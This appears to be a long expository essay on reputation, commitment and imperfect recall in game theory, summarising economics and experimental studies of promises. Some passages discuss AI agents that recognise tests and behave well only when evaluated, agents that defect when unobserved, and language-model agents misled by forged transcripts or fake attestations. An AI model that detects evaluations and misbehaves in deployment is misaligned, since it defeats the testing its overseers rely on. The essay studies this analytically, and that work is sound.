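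A longer record should discourage slacking because it exposes each sloppy job to more buyers, but it also gives each of those buyers less reason to refuse. Suppose K is 3 and buyers expect an ordinary seller to slack in every third round. A buyer who sees one sloppy job in the last three rounds knows that the seller isn't the commitment type, but puts the chance of another sloppy job this round at about one third, and so trusts. The seller can then slack every third round and average 1.17, more than the 1 from constant effort, so the buyers' expectation is correct. Buyers average 0.5, instead of the 1 they would get from constant effort.

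This can't happen when K = 1. By the no-back-loop property, a seller who slacks after a careful round will never work hard again, so buyers who see a sloppy job refuse. The seller then gets 0 from that point on, which is worse than what constant effort would earn.

Knowing the exact order of the last K actions doesn't solve the problem. Pei shows that if K is large and the commitment type is unlikely, there are equilibria in which both sides do worse than they would with constant effort and trust. The table gives the results for a patient seller in the service game when the commitment type is unlikely.

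| What each new buyer sees | Is the seller sure of nearly 1? | Are buyers sure of nearly 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Every past action | Yes | No |
| The last action only | Yes | Yes |
| Counts for the last K rounds, K at least 2 | Yes | No |
| The exact order of the last K actions, K large | No | No |

More information can thus hurt both the seller and the buyers. These are worst cases, and each of these records also allows an equilibrium in which the seller always works hard and buyers trust.

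Pei contrasts these results with a model by Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in which buyers see the exact order of the seller's past actions and effort lowers the seller's payoff *more* when the buyer trusts. In every stationary equilibrium, the seller builds up a clean record, exploits it and then rebuilds it. The seller can be sure of the commitment payoff only if K is large enough, and how large depends on the initial probability of the commitment type.

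The difference in costs is enough to undo Pei's guarantee. If effort in the service game cost 0.8 with trust and 0.5 without it, there would be an equilibrium, even with K = 1, in which buyers sometimes refuse after careful work and the seller gets less than 1. This limits how widely the guarantee applies, because a customer who buys the premium version could easily be harder to satisfy.

### Records that the seller can edit

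So far the seller could influence the record only by working well or badly. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) lets the seller erase each round's entry for less than it costs to do good work. Real sellers can get bad reviews deleted by bribing customers or threatening to sue them. Pei cites a finding by Nosko and Tadelis that 99.3 per cent of eBay reviews were positive, although a large fraction of buyers were dissatisfied.

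In this model, an honest seller always works hard and never erases entries from its record, while an opportunist does whatever maximizes its payoff. Buyers see the remaining entries but not how many are missing. If sellers stay in the market long enough on average, the opportunist's payoff is close to 0 in every equilibrium, even if nearly all sellers are honest.

An opportunist who erases every sloppy job has a spotless record that differs from an honest seller's only in length. When honest sellers stay in the market for a long time, most of them have long records, so buyers distrust short ones. The opportunist can easily keep the same record by slacking and erasing the job, and will do careful work only if each new entry raises future payoffs quickly. If every opportunist keeps a spotless record, trust grows too slowly to make careful work worthwhile. Some opportunists must therefore give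 up and leave a sloppy job on the record, after which they get 0. Since giving up is one of the opportunist's best choices, the alternatives can't be worth much more.

Showing buyers only part of the record does not necessarily help. In the service game, if the seller is less than 50% likely to be honest, the opportunist's payoff stays close to 0 whatever rule honest sellers use to disclose their records.

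### Reputations that wear away

Even a complete record that nobody can edit may show results instead of effort. For example, careful work might satisfy the customer 90 per cent of the time and sloppy work 40 per cent, while later buyers see only whether each customer was satisfied.

Without a commitment type, the seller can then get at most 0.9. Slacking gains the seller half a point and raises the chance of a bad result by 50 percentage points, so to deter slacking, a bad result has to take a full point from the seller's later sales. A seller who always works hard still has bad results in a tenth of rounds, so loses an average of 0.1 per round.

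If buyers think the commitment type is possible, a patient seller can again count on nearly 1, which is more than repetition alone can provide. But Mailath describes a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) in which the reputation doesn't last, because buyers eventually become certain that an ordinary seller is ordinary. The theorem assumes that results give buyers statistical evidence of effort, that any result can follow any level of effort, and that ordinary sellers would rather not act like the commitment type once buyers trust them.

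The reputation wears away because a seller with a very good one has little to lose from a single bad result. If buyers are 99 per cent sure they are facing the commitment type, and think an ordinary seller would slack this time, they are still 94 per cent sure after a bad result. An ordinary seller will therefore slack now and then. This makes the seller's average results worse than the commitment type's, and with enough results buyers can tell the two apart. From then on, the seller can get at most 0.9.

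In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2015) call the guaranteed minimum payoff "asymptotically irrelevant" in such cases. The guarantee covers the seller's payoff over the whole game, as viewed from the start, because a patient seller can have many good rounds before buyers learn the truth. It doesn't cover the seller's payoff in later rounds, and a buyer who arrives late can't rely on it.

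### New names and no names

If a new name is free and buyers trust newcomers, a record won't deter slacking, because a seller can slack under a different name every round and get 1.5 each time. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that a large degree of cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players.

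In the service game, the dues could be one round in which the buyer refuses and the seller slacks, so that both get 0. After that, buyers trust the name until it has a sloppy job on record. A trusted seller who slacks gets 1.5, then 0 under a new name, and then 1 per round again. Slacking is no better than constant effort if δ is at least 1/2. This threshold would be 1/3 if nobody could change names. Longer dues bring it closer to 1/3, but honest newcomers lose more rounds of trade.

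Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium, including one that treats newcomers well, can sustain significantly more cooperation than paying dues does. Their proof covers large populations in which players meet at random, have finite lives, can change names and occasionally make mistakes. It doesn't rule out doing better by charging for names. In the service game, a fee of 0.5/δ for each new name would deter slacking without losing any trade. The fee works like a bond, except that an honest seller doesn't get it back.

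Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that strangers who meet at random can sometimes cooperate even if they can't recognise one another or consult a record. Each person cooperates until they encounter a defection, and then defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the community and eventually comes back to the person who started it.

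Suppose four people play the effort game in this way, with new random pairs in each round. Someone who slacks gains a point immediately and may gain another in the next round from a partner who hasn't yet met a slacker, but soon everyone is slacking. Working hard is the better choice if δ is at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair. In a larger community, the consequences take longer to reach the person who slacked first, so δ has to be closer to 1.

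This makes cooperation possible only among people who keep returning and remember how others have treated them. It doesn't help the one-time buyers in the service game, because a cheated buyer never plays again and can't warn anyone. It is also fragile, since one accident ends cooperation for everybody. Pei's paper on endogenous records cites a result by Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) that in games like the prisoner's dilemma, everyone's payoff is close to the minimum in every equilibrium if the community may include people who always defect.

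### A reputation for keeping one's word

All these reputations are for working hard, but a seller could also become known for keeping its word. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a seller that announces its intended effort each round. Customers see the current announcement and whether the seller kept its word in past rounds, but not what it promised or did in those rounds.

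This is useful when circumstances change. In their example, conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. High effort for a trusting customer earns the firm 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, so a firm known for always working hard would average 0. A firm known for keeping its word could instead promise high effort in good conditions and admit to low effort in bad ones. It would average 0.5, because it would earn 1 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones, when the customer refuses.

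Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm can secure nearly this payoff in every equilibrium if customers think it may be an honest type, which keeps its word whenever it can. Their result also requires that any action may sometimes be impossible, and that the firm usually knows which actions are possible when it makes its announcement. Without such constraints, the firm gets 0 in some equilibria. The honest type chooses its own announcements, and if it never promised high effort, customers could take that promise as a sign of an opportunist. When low effort is sometimes impossible, for example during an inspection, honest firms have to promise high effort at least occasionally.

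A firm may also discover too late that it can't keep a promise. Lincoln Electric had promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but in 1992 losses abroad made it hard to pay high bonuses. The theorem allows for such failures if they are rare. As in Pei's work on short memories, letting customers see more can make matters worse. If they see every past announcement and action, the guarantee can fail, because the firm must then also make the promises an honest firm would make.

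Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considered a speaker who reports facts instead of plans. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy who gains by misleading them. Because each accurate report makes a later lie more effective, an enemy may tell the truth for a long time and then lie when enough is at stake. So a perfect record on unimportant questions is weak evidence that the speaker will tell the truth about an important one.

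Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, asked when a record can replace a commitment to a rule for disclosing facts. In their example, one in three products is good, and the seller knows which. The seller gets 1 from every sale, but buyers want a product only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. With only one product to sell, the seller would recommend it whether or not it was good, so the buyer ignores the recommendation and doesn't buy, and the seller gets 0.

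A seller who could commit to telling the truth would average 1/3. The seller's best rule is to recommend every good product and half of the bad ones. A recommended product is then good half the time, which is just enough for buyers to accept it, and the seller averages 2/3.

A public record of recommendations and true quality can sustain truth-telling but not this more profitable rule. The seller will lie about just half of the bad products only if lying and telling the truth are equally profitable. Each lie must therefore lose the seller a full point in later sales, which cancels the gain, and the average is again 1/3. If reviews are correct only 90 per cent of the time, buyers also punish honest recommendations by mistake, and the average falls to about 0.30. Best and Quigley prove that a patient speaker's record fully replaces commitment only if feedback is perfect and the best rule doesn't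 randomise.

They offer two remedies. If feedback is perfect, the seller can toss a coin under a cup before each sale and recommend a bad product only if the coin lands heads. The buyer lifts the cup afterwards and records the result. Later buyers can then tell a permitted lie from a forbidden one, and the seller gets the full 2/3.

If feedback is noisy, a rating service can check the seller's reviews after a long run of sales and publish only "good" or "bad". If too many reviews are negative, the rating is "bad" for a fixed time. Buyers don't know when the next check is due, so they can't tell when the seller could safely lie. The seller's average payoff can then get arbitrarily close to what commitment would give. According to the published version of *Persuasion for the long run*, coarse summaries can support, without loss, any communication equilibrium that the speaker prefers to one-shot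 cheap talk.

Best and Quigley see some support for this in a 2002 rule that made American brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 per cent of the total, and prices responded more strongly to those that remained. We would expect both changes if a summary record made the advice more credible, but a single rule change can't show that the record caused them.

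## What an agent that forgets can and cannot promise

Reputation depends on what others remember about an agent. The agent's own memory matters too, because an agent that has forgotten what it said it would do can't set out to do it. In game theory, an agent has *imperfect recall* if it loses information it once held. Different kinds of forgetting remove different incentives.

### Four ways to lack memory

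A buyer that forgets its past partners can't punish sellers for cheating, but it still has reason to behave well if the sellers remember it.

An agent may forget its own promises. A seller that forgets a promise still has a reason to keep it if breaking it would lose customers, but the seller no longer knows what it has to do. Forgetting does remove any reluctance to break the promise, because nobody can feel bound by a promise they don't know about.

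An agent that doesn't know which round it is in can't plan to break a promise in the final one. Suppose Susan and Roberto will play the effort game exactly 100 times, and each can see what happened in the previous round but can't count rounds. Both follow the trigger strategy. After the first round, a player could be in any of the other 99 rounds, so slacking gains one point now and loses one point in each of 49 later rounds on average. Backward induction can't start, because neither player can tell when they are in round 100.

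An agent may be one of several identical copies, such as a program that a company runs in all its shops. The program can't cheat in one shop without also cheating in every shop that looks the same to it, so the company can't have it cheat only in the shop where cheating would be safe.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) calls an agent *forgetful* if it has lost information but can still use a different rule at each decision. An agent is *absent-minded* if it must use the same rule at more than one decision. Agents that don't know which round it is and agents that are copies are both absent-minded.

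### The absentminded driver

The best-known problem about such agents comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver in a bar is planning his trip home by highway. Home is off the second exit, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out external aids. Without that rule, the driver could put a coin on the dashboard at the first exit and get home every time.

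The driver needs one rule for both exits. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, but he can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, and it is worth 4/3.

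Now suppose he reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under the plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, three in five of the exits he comes to are first exits, so he puts the chance of being at the first at 0.6. From the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². From the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. If he could choose a new p for the rest of the trip, he would maximise

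0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 under the plan. He seems to have a reason to exit twice as often as he intended, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. The only rule he would not want to revise this way is to exit with probability 5/9, and its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is only about 1.19.

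Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. They argued that the driver controls only what he does at the exit he has reached, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose the plan is to continue with probability 2/3. He is then at the first exit with probability 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.4. Exiting now gives him an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives him an expected 2 at the first exit (a one-third chance of 4 and a two-thirds chance of 1) and 1 at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The expected payoffs are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

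Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were not persuaded. They asked why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will face identical circumstances at the next exit. The question is fair, but the same point is also a reason not to change the plan. If he reasons the same way at both exits, he will switch to p = 1/3 at the first one, which lowers the expected payoff of the whole trip from 4/3 to 1. The figure of 1.8 is based on a 40 per cent chance that he passed the first exit while following the old plan, but a driver who revises his plan at exits would have revised it there too.

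The disagreement is mostly about how to justify the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call following the plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to the model and argues that modelers should never describe two decisions on the same path as a single decision point.

The driver can follow the plan without remembering that he made it. He still knows the payoffs, so he can work out the figure of 2/3 again at each exit, as long as he judges a rule by its payoff over the whole trip. A blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* defends this option.

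This is harder when copies work for different people. Suppose Susan and Roberto each use a copy of the same program to play the effort game, and both copies receive the same text. A copy that takes the other's action as given will slack, since that gains a point. A copy that expects the other to make the same choice will work hard, since 7 is better than 6. Both ways of reasoning permit the driver's plan, because both exits are part of one trip with one payoff, but they lead to opposite actions here. Tennenholtz's program avoids the problem by comparing the two texts before choosing, since slacking would require a different text.

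### Promises that nobody remembers making

An agent that forgets the driver's plan can work it out again from the payoffs, but it can't do this with most promises. The resulting limits on a forgetful agent are a deduction from the service game, not a published result.

Suppose the seller says, "I will do careful work," and has forgotten this by the time the work begins. It then has the same information as if it had said nothing, so the promise doesn't change the probability that it works hard. The statement can still be true and even informative as a description, for example if the seller is a program that always works hard. But the buyer is then relying on the program's rule of conduct, which would have produced the same work without a promise.

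A general rule can't contain the details of a particular promise, such as delivery on Tuesday or a lower price for one customer. To keep such a promise, an agent that forgets needs an external record and a rule such as "keep the promises in this file". The record can be short, because a seller can keep its word without knowing why it made the promise. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an officer who can't convey the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell them whether to fire. They add that someone who can't memorise a detailed report may still remember its conclusion about what to do.

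### "You promised me a discount"

The record must also be genuine. Suppose a buyer tells a seller with no memory, "You promised me a discount." Every buyer wants the seller to believe this claim whether or not it is true, so it isn't self-signaling and the seller learns nothing from it.

Suppose one buyer in ten really holds such a promise, and the seller loses L in later business by breaking one. If every buyer claims to hold one, honouring a claim costs the seller 20 and refusing it costs L/10 on average, so the seller should refuse unless L is above 200. If L is 100, the seller breaks every real promise, although each would be worth keeping. If L is 300, the seller gives ten discounts for every one it promised. In both cases, buyers with a promise get the same as buyers without one, so the promise is worthless to them.

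A record that the buyer could have written is no better evidence than the buyer's own claim. This is a practical problem for a language-model agent, which learns about its earlier dealings only from text. A made-up transcript of last week's conversation, pasted in by the buyer, may look just like a real one.

The solution is to authenticate the record, so the seller can check that it wrote the promise and that nobody has changed it. One method is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The signature turns cheap talk into verifiable evidence, so false claims fail, and the seller honours the real ones whenever L is above 20.

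The seller can't remember whether it has already given the discount, so a buyer could use the same signed promise every week unless someone marks it as spent. A buyer who can't fake a promise could still hide one, showing the seller's promise of a discount but not their own promise to order ten more items. Putting both promises in one signed document prevents this. The buyer should also keep a copy, since a seller might alter or lose its own records. Even then, the signature gives the seller no motive to keep the promise, so if L is 10, the seller will read a genuine promise and break it.

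### Testing an agent before trusting it

Lacking memory can also be an advantage. If an agent keeps no memory between encounters, others can find out in advance what it will do by running a trial, because the trial doesn't change the agent.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to run a copy of the other. In its example, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects the assistant to defect, so she declines and neither gains anything.

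Suppose Alice can simulate the assistant for $7,000 and then trust it only if it cooperated. In one equilibrium, Bobble makes the assistant defect 7 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. Simulation saves her $100,000 whenever the assistant would have defected, so it saves $7,000 on average, which equals its cost. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and a one-in-six chance of $150,000 by defecting, worth the same on average. Alice averages $16,250. If simulation cost only $1,000, she would use it just as often, but Bobble would make the assistant defect only 1 per cent of the time.

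The service game works in the same way. If simulating the seller lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.05, then in one equilibrium the seller slacks 10 per cent of the time, and the buyer simulates one time in three and otherwise trusts. The seller averages 1, its full commitment payoff, and the buyer averages 0.85. But the bad equilibrium still exists, because a buyer who is certain that the seller will slack has no reason to simulate. In the effort game, simulation achieves nothing, because slacking is dominant.

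Kovařík and colleagues proved that when two players fail to cooperate only because one doesn't trust the other, letting the first simulate the second creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided the simulation takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can leave both players worse off. Suppose two partners can earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them then protects her share with a password. If the other could simulate her, he would learn the password and steal the money, so she refuses to start the project.

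The method also has demanding conditions. The simulation must predict the agent's exact action, including the result of any random choice. The simulated agent must be the one that later plays, but its owner could supply false code or change the code afterwards. The owner must be willing to reveal how the agent works, and the agent must be unable to tell a simulation from the real game.

That last condition makes the tested agent an absentminded driver, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, explain. It must not know whether it is in a test or whether it has been through one before. Suppose a seller does one trial job and then one real job for a buyer who trusts any seller that passes the trial. The seller can't tell which job is which, and gets 0 if it slacks in the trial. If it works carefully with probability g, its average payoff is

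g × [g + 1.5(1 − g)] = 1.5g − 0.5g²

The value of g rises to 1, so the seller always works carefully. One trial is enough for this, even though the seller would slack if it knew the job was real.

A stronger temptation to misbehave requires more testing. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, an agent in use gets a payoff of 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If the tester runs up to two tests, each happening with probability 4/5, the agent does best by behaving well only about 55 per cent of the time. Further tests would encourage better behaviour and catch more misbehaving agents.

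All this fails if the agent can recognise a test. Tewolde and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel vehicles detected emissions tests. An agent without memory can do the same by following a rule such as "work carefully if the customer's name is Test User", and it will follow this rule as reliably as any other. A trial therefore shows only how the agent treats inputs that it can't distinguish from the trial. Kovařík and colleagues note that it may become difficult to make simulations indistinguishable from reality as situations get more complicated and AI agents more capable.

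### Promising to forget

An agent can also promise to forget. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that someone selling a secret has to reveal it to show what it is worth, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. The buyer could promise not to use the secret without paying, but once they know the secret, they would rather break that promise.

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose a solution in which AI agents inspect the secret and forget it if there is no deal. The agents run in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents. The buyer gives their agent a budget, the inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything.

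Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's backing and 40 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 40, and the investor gets 0. In the secure environment, the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the investor pays 70 for something worth 100. The program is a commitment in the strict sense because it has removed the investor's option of taking the idea for free.

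This protection works only until the secret is valuable enough to make breaking into the hardware worthwhile. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each colluding provider adds an independent 20 per cent chance that the theft comes to light, and each pays a penalty C if it does. Their formula then gives the maximum value of a safe secret as 0.25C if k is 1, about 2.9C if k is 3 and about 83C if k is 10. If a secret is worth more than that, the inventor can reveal only part of it. Agents may also make mistakes in bargaining, so the buyer should cap the budget and the inventor's agent should be able to reject a low offer.

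Schlegel and Sun (2025) study forgetting more generally in *Conditional Recall* by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories. Others can see a player take the pill. In an example they credit to Wei Dai, a shop meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product equally on both days, and that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

A shop that remembers its customers charges 0.30 on the first day. On the second day, it charges 0.60 to those who bought and 0.30 to those who didn't. Customers foresee the increase, so only those with a value of at least 0.60 buy on the first day. Over the two days, the shop earns 0.90 from each of these customers, who make up 40 per cent of the total, and 0.30 from each of the next 30 per cent, for an average of 0.45 per customer. A shop that forgets its customers charges 0.50 on both days and earns an average of 0.50. It earns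 more because customers no longer have a reason to hide how much they would pay.

Forgetting can also remove the reason to carry out a threat. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang extorts money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, to frighten the rest. If all the owners visibly forget the past, a killing can't influence anyone, so the gang accepts small payments. If only one owner forgets, that owner gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others.

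But a promise to forget is no more credible than other promises. Suppose customers believe the shop forgets, but it secretly keeps a list. On the second day it can offer 0.25 to those who refused to pay 0.50, which raises its average earnings from 0.50 to about 0.56, so the promise to forget is not self-committing. Customers who suspect there is a list will wait for the lower price unless their value is at least 0.75, and the shop loses the advantage of forgetting.

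People can't prove that they have forgotten something, and Schlegel and Sun note that a program could keep a hidden copy unless technology prevents it. A trusted execution environment can produce an *attestation*, a signed proof of which program it is running, so others can check that the program deletes what it should. But researchers have extracted information from such hardware by observing its timing and memory access patterns.

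The agent inside also has to recognise that it is safe to speak. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten language models, each acting for the seller of an invention. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told in the prompt that there was no secure environment and 0.45 when they were told there was one. It was 0.47 when a tool also reported a valid attestation, and 0.09 when the tool reported a failed one.

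An unsupported sentence thus had a much larger average effect than the proof that followed it, but the models differed widely. With a valid attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 71 per cent. Only the failed attestation had the same effect on all ten models, reducing what they revealed. An agent that believes an unsupported sentence about its surroundings may also believe one about a discount it promised, although Bottazzi and Park did not test this.

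None of the agents was really in a secure environment, and the attestations were fake. Bottazzi and Park also had to assume that an agent reveals more when it feels safer. If the test ran in real secure hardware, nobody outside could read the replies to score them.

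## What people do with promises, past conduct and both

In a single play of the service game, a promise of careful work should change nothing if the seller cares only about the payoffs in the table. People in experiments may also care about keeping their word or not letting someone down.

### Promises in a single encounter

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) ran a game at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that closely resembles the service game. Player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or go in. If A goes in, player B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 unless it lands on 1. Rolling therefore costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a 1. As in the service game, A should trust B only if the chance of good conduct is above one half.

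In some conditions, B could first write A any message on a sheet of paper. B then chose without knowing whether A had gone in, and each person played only once. Two conditions raised the payoff from staying out to $7, so A had less to gain by trusting B.

| Condition | A went in | B rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out pays $5, no messages | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Staying out pays $5, B writes to A | 74% | 67% | 50% |
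| Staying out pays $5, A writes to B | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| Staying out pays $7, no messages | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| Staying out pays $7, B writes to A | 47% | 49% | 31% |

When A could get $5 by staying out, messages from B made going in the better choice on average. Going in paid A about $4.40 without the messages and $6.70 with them. Messages from A had no clear effect, so contact alone was not enough.

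The promises seem to have made the difference. Of the 48 Bs who wrote that they would roll, 38 did. Of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing, only 14 did. Some of this gap could be because people who already meant to roll were more willing to say so. But that can't explain why more Bs rolled when they could write.

Subjects might also have kept their promises because they wanted to look good to the experimenter. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this by repeating the experiment with a double-blind procedure, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

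People kept these promises far more often than in Charness's Barcelona prisoner's dilemma, where they kept only one in ten. The Barcelona subjects made promises in fixed wording, played ten rounds, and had to worry that their partner would defect. B didn't have that worry, because B's choice mattered only if A had already trusted B.

### Guilt, or attachment to one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is *guilt aversion*. A guilt-averse person feels bad about giving other people less than those people expected. Let τ be B's estimate of the probability A assigns to B rolling. B then believes that A expects 10τ dollars and that not rolling would disappoint A by that amount. If γ is B's sensitivity to guilt, not rolling is worth 14 − 10γτ to B and rolling is worth 10, so B rolls if γτ is above 0.4.

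A promise can work by raising τ. In the $5 game, Bs' average estimate was 46 per cent without messages and 64 per cent with messages from B. For a B with γ = 0.7, guilt is worth $3.22 at the lower figure, which is less than the $4 cost of rolling. At the higher figure it is worth $4.48, so this B would roll.

Charness and Dufwenberg measured τ by asking Bs, after they had chosen, to guess what the As who went in had guessed about them, and paid $5 for a close answer. In all five conditions, Bs who rolled gave higher figures than Bs who didn't. When B could write and staying out paid $5, the average was 73 per cent for Bs who rolled and 45 per cent for those who didn't.

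Charness and Dufwenberg argued against the rival explanation that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. They compared Bs who could write messages with Bs who could only receive them. Among Bs with the same τ, those who could write were no more likely to roll. But the comparison covers 88 people, and only 24 of the 42 who could write had promised anything.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that the causation behind the correlation between τ and rolling could run the other way, since a person who intends to roll may assume that others expect it. A promise creates an obligation and raises expectations at the same time, so one has to separate these effects to know which matters.

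Vanberg did this by switching partners. In Jena, 192 students played eight rounds, each with someone new. Partners exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll. The computer then picked one person in each pair to be the "dictator", who faced B's choice with euros instead of dollars, and gave half of the dictators a new partner. Dictators knew about the switch and could read what someone else had told their new partner, but the partners didn't know whether they had been switched. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected the same treatment either way. The table shows the dictators' average estimate of their partner's expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often they rolled.

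| Dictator's position | Estimated expectation | Rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Promised this partner to roll | 0.80 | 73% |
| Promised someone else; new partner holds another person's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| Promised someone else; new partner holds no promise | 0.62 | 52% |
| Made no promise; same partner | 0.60 | 52% |

Another person's promise raised the dictator's estimate from 0.62 to 0.76 but hardly changed what the dictator did. The dictator's own promise to this partner raised the rate by about 20 percentage points. Guilt at disappointing expectations can't explain this, because the expectations in the first two rows were nearly the same. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own promises. About half of the dictators gave up €4 even without a promise, so promises account for only part of the generosity in these games.

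Expectations may still play some role. Dictators with higher estimates rolled more often within each condition, but they may only have been projecting their own plans onto their partners. *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) reports that a later experiment, *Promises and expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017), found evidence that expectations cause people to keep promises.

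The two motives depend on memory differently. Someone who hates to disappoint others needs to know only what they expect, and could honour a forgotten promise after reading about it. To be moved by attachment to their own word, a person has to accept that they gave it. Vanberg's switched dictators had read a genuine promise and knew that its recipient was counting on it, but the promise lost most of its effect because somebody else had made it.

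Either motive can make a promise in the service game self-committing. A trusted seller who would feel more than half a point worse after breaking a promise will do careful work. The promise still isn't self-signaling, but the buyer should trust if more than half of the sellers who make it would keep it. In Santa Barbara, nearly four in five kept theirs.

### Which words bind, and who has to say them

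*Which Words Bond?* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) compares statements of fact with statements of intention as ways to influence a listener. In its game, two players can each contribute to a joint project, but only one knows whether the return is low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate return the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the informed player does best by getting the other to contribute and then contributing nothing.

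Informed players who could talk only about the return contributed nothing in 94 per cent of the intermediate cases. This fell to 68 per cent when they could talk only about their own contribution, and those who said "I contribute" actually contributed 41 per cent of the time. Neither set of messages was binding, and standard theory predicts that it shouldn't matter which set players could use. When the informed player had to move first and the other player could see the contribution, informed players contributed nothing in only 19 per cent of the intermediate cases.

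Serra-Garcia and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on a dislike of lying. The first is that speakers give up less by being honest when they talk about contributions. A speaker who admits that the return is intermediate loses the other player's contribution, but a speaker who says "I contribute" can make the statement true by contributing. The second is that "I contribute" resembles a promise, and people may feel more strongly about promises than about other statements.

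The effect of promises also depends on whether people have to make them. Casal and colleagues recruited 3,003 Americans online to play a five-player chain game, a longer version of the centipede game. Each player in turn can take or pass. The first can take 10 points, the second 20, and so on up to 50 for the fifth. When one player takes, the others get 5 each. If all five pass, each gets 30. The fifth player earns more by taking, so by backward induction every earlier player should take as well.

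In three of the four conditions, every player after the first could send a message to the player just before them in the chain, who read it before choosing. The only messages allowed were "I promise to Pass" and "I promise to Take".

| Condition | Promised to pass | Of these, passed | All players who passed | Complete chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 61% | 7.2% |
| Compulsory message | 81% | 78% | 69% | 14.6% |
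| Optional message | 60% | 81% | 64% | 10.4% |
| Optional message costing 5 points | 27% | 82% | 60% | 7.6% |

Only the compulsory message reliably raised cooperation above the level without messages. The three message conditions differed mainly in how many promises people made. People kept their promises about equally often whether the message was compulsory, optional or paid for, and listeners responded to all three kinds of promise about equally, passing 75 to 80 per cent of the time.

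Compulsory messages seem to have made some players cooperate who would otherwise have kept quiet. When messages were optional, silent players passed only 39 per cent of the time. If the players in the two conditions were otherwise alike, those who would have stayed silent passed about 55 per cent of the time when they had to choose a promise. This estimate is rough because the overall difference between the two conditions is only five points. Casal and colleagues suggest that players feel uncomfortable acting against a position they had to take, or that they read the compulsory message as a sign that they ought to cooperate.

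A gain of eight percentage points is modest compared with the 23 or 24 points that free-form messages produced in Santa Barbara. The form of communication seems to matter in general. A 2010 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, which Casal and colleagues cite, found that communication increases cooperation on average and that talking face to face is particularly effective.

### Words against a record of past conduct

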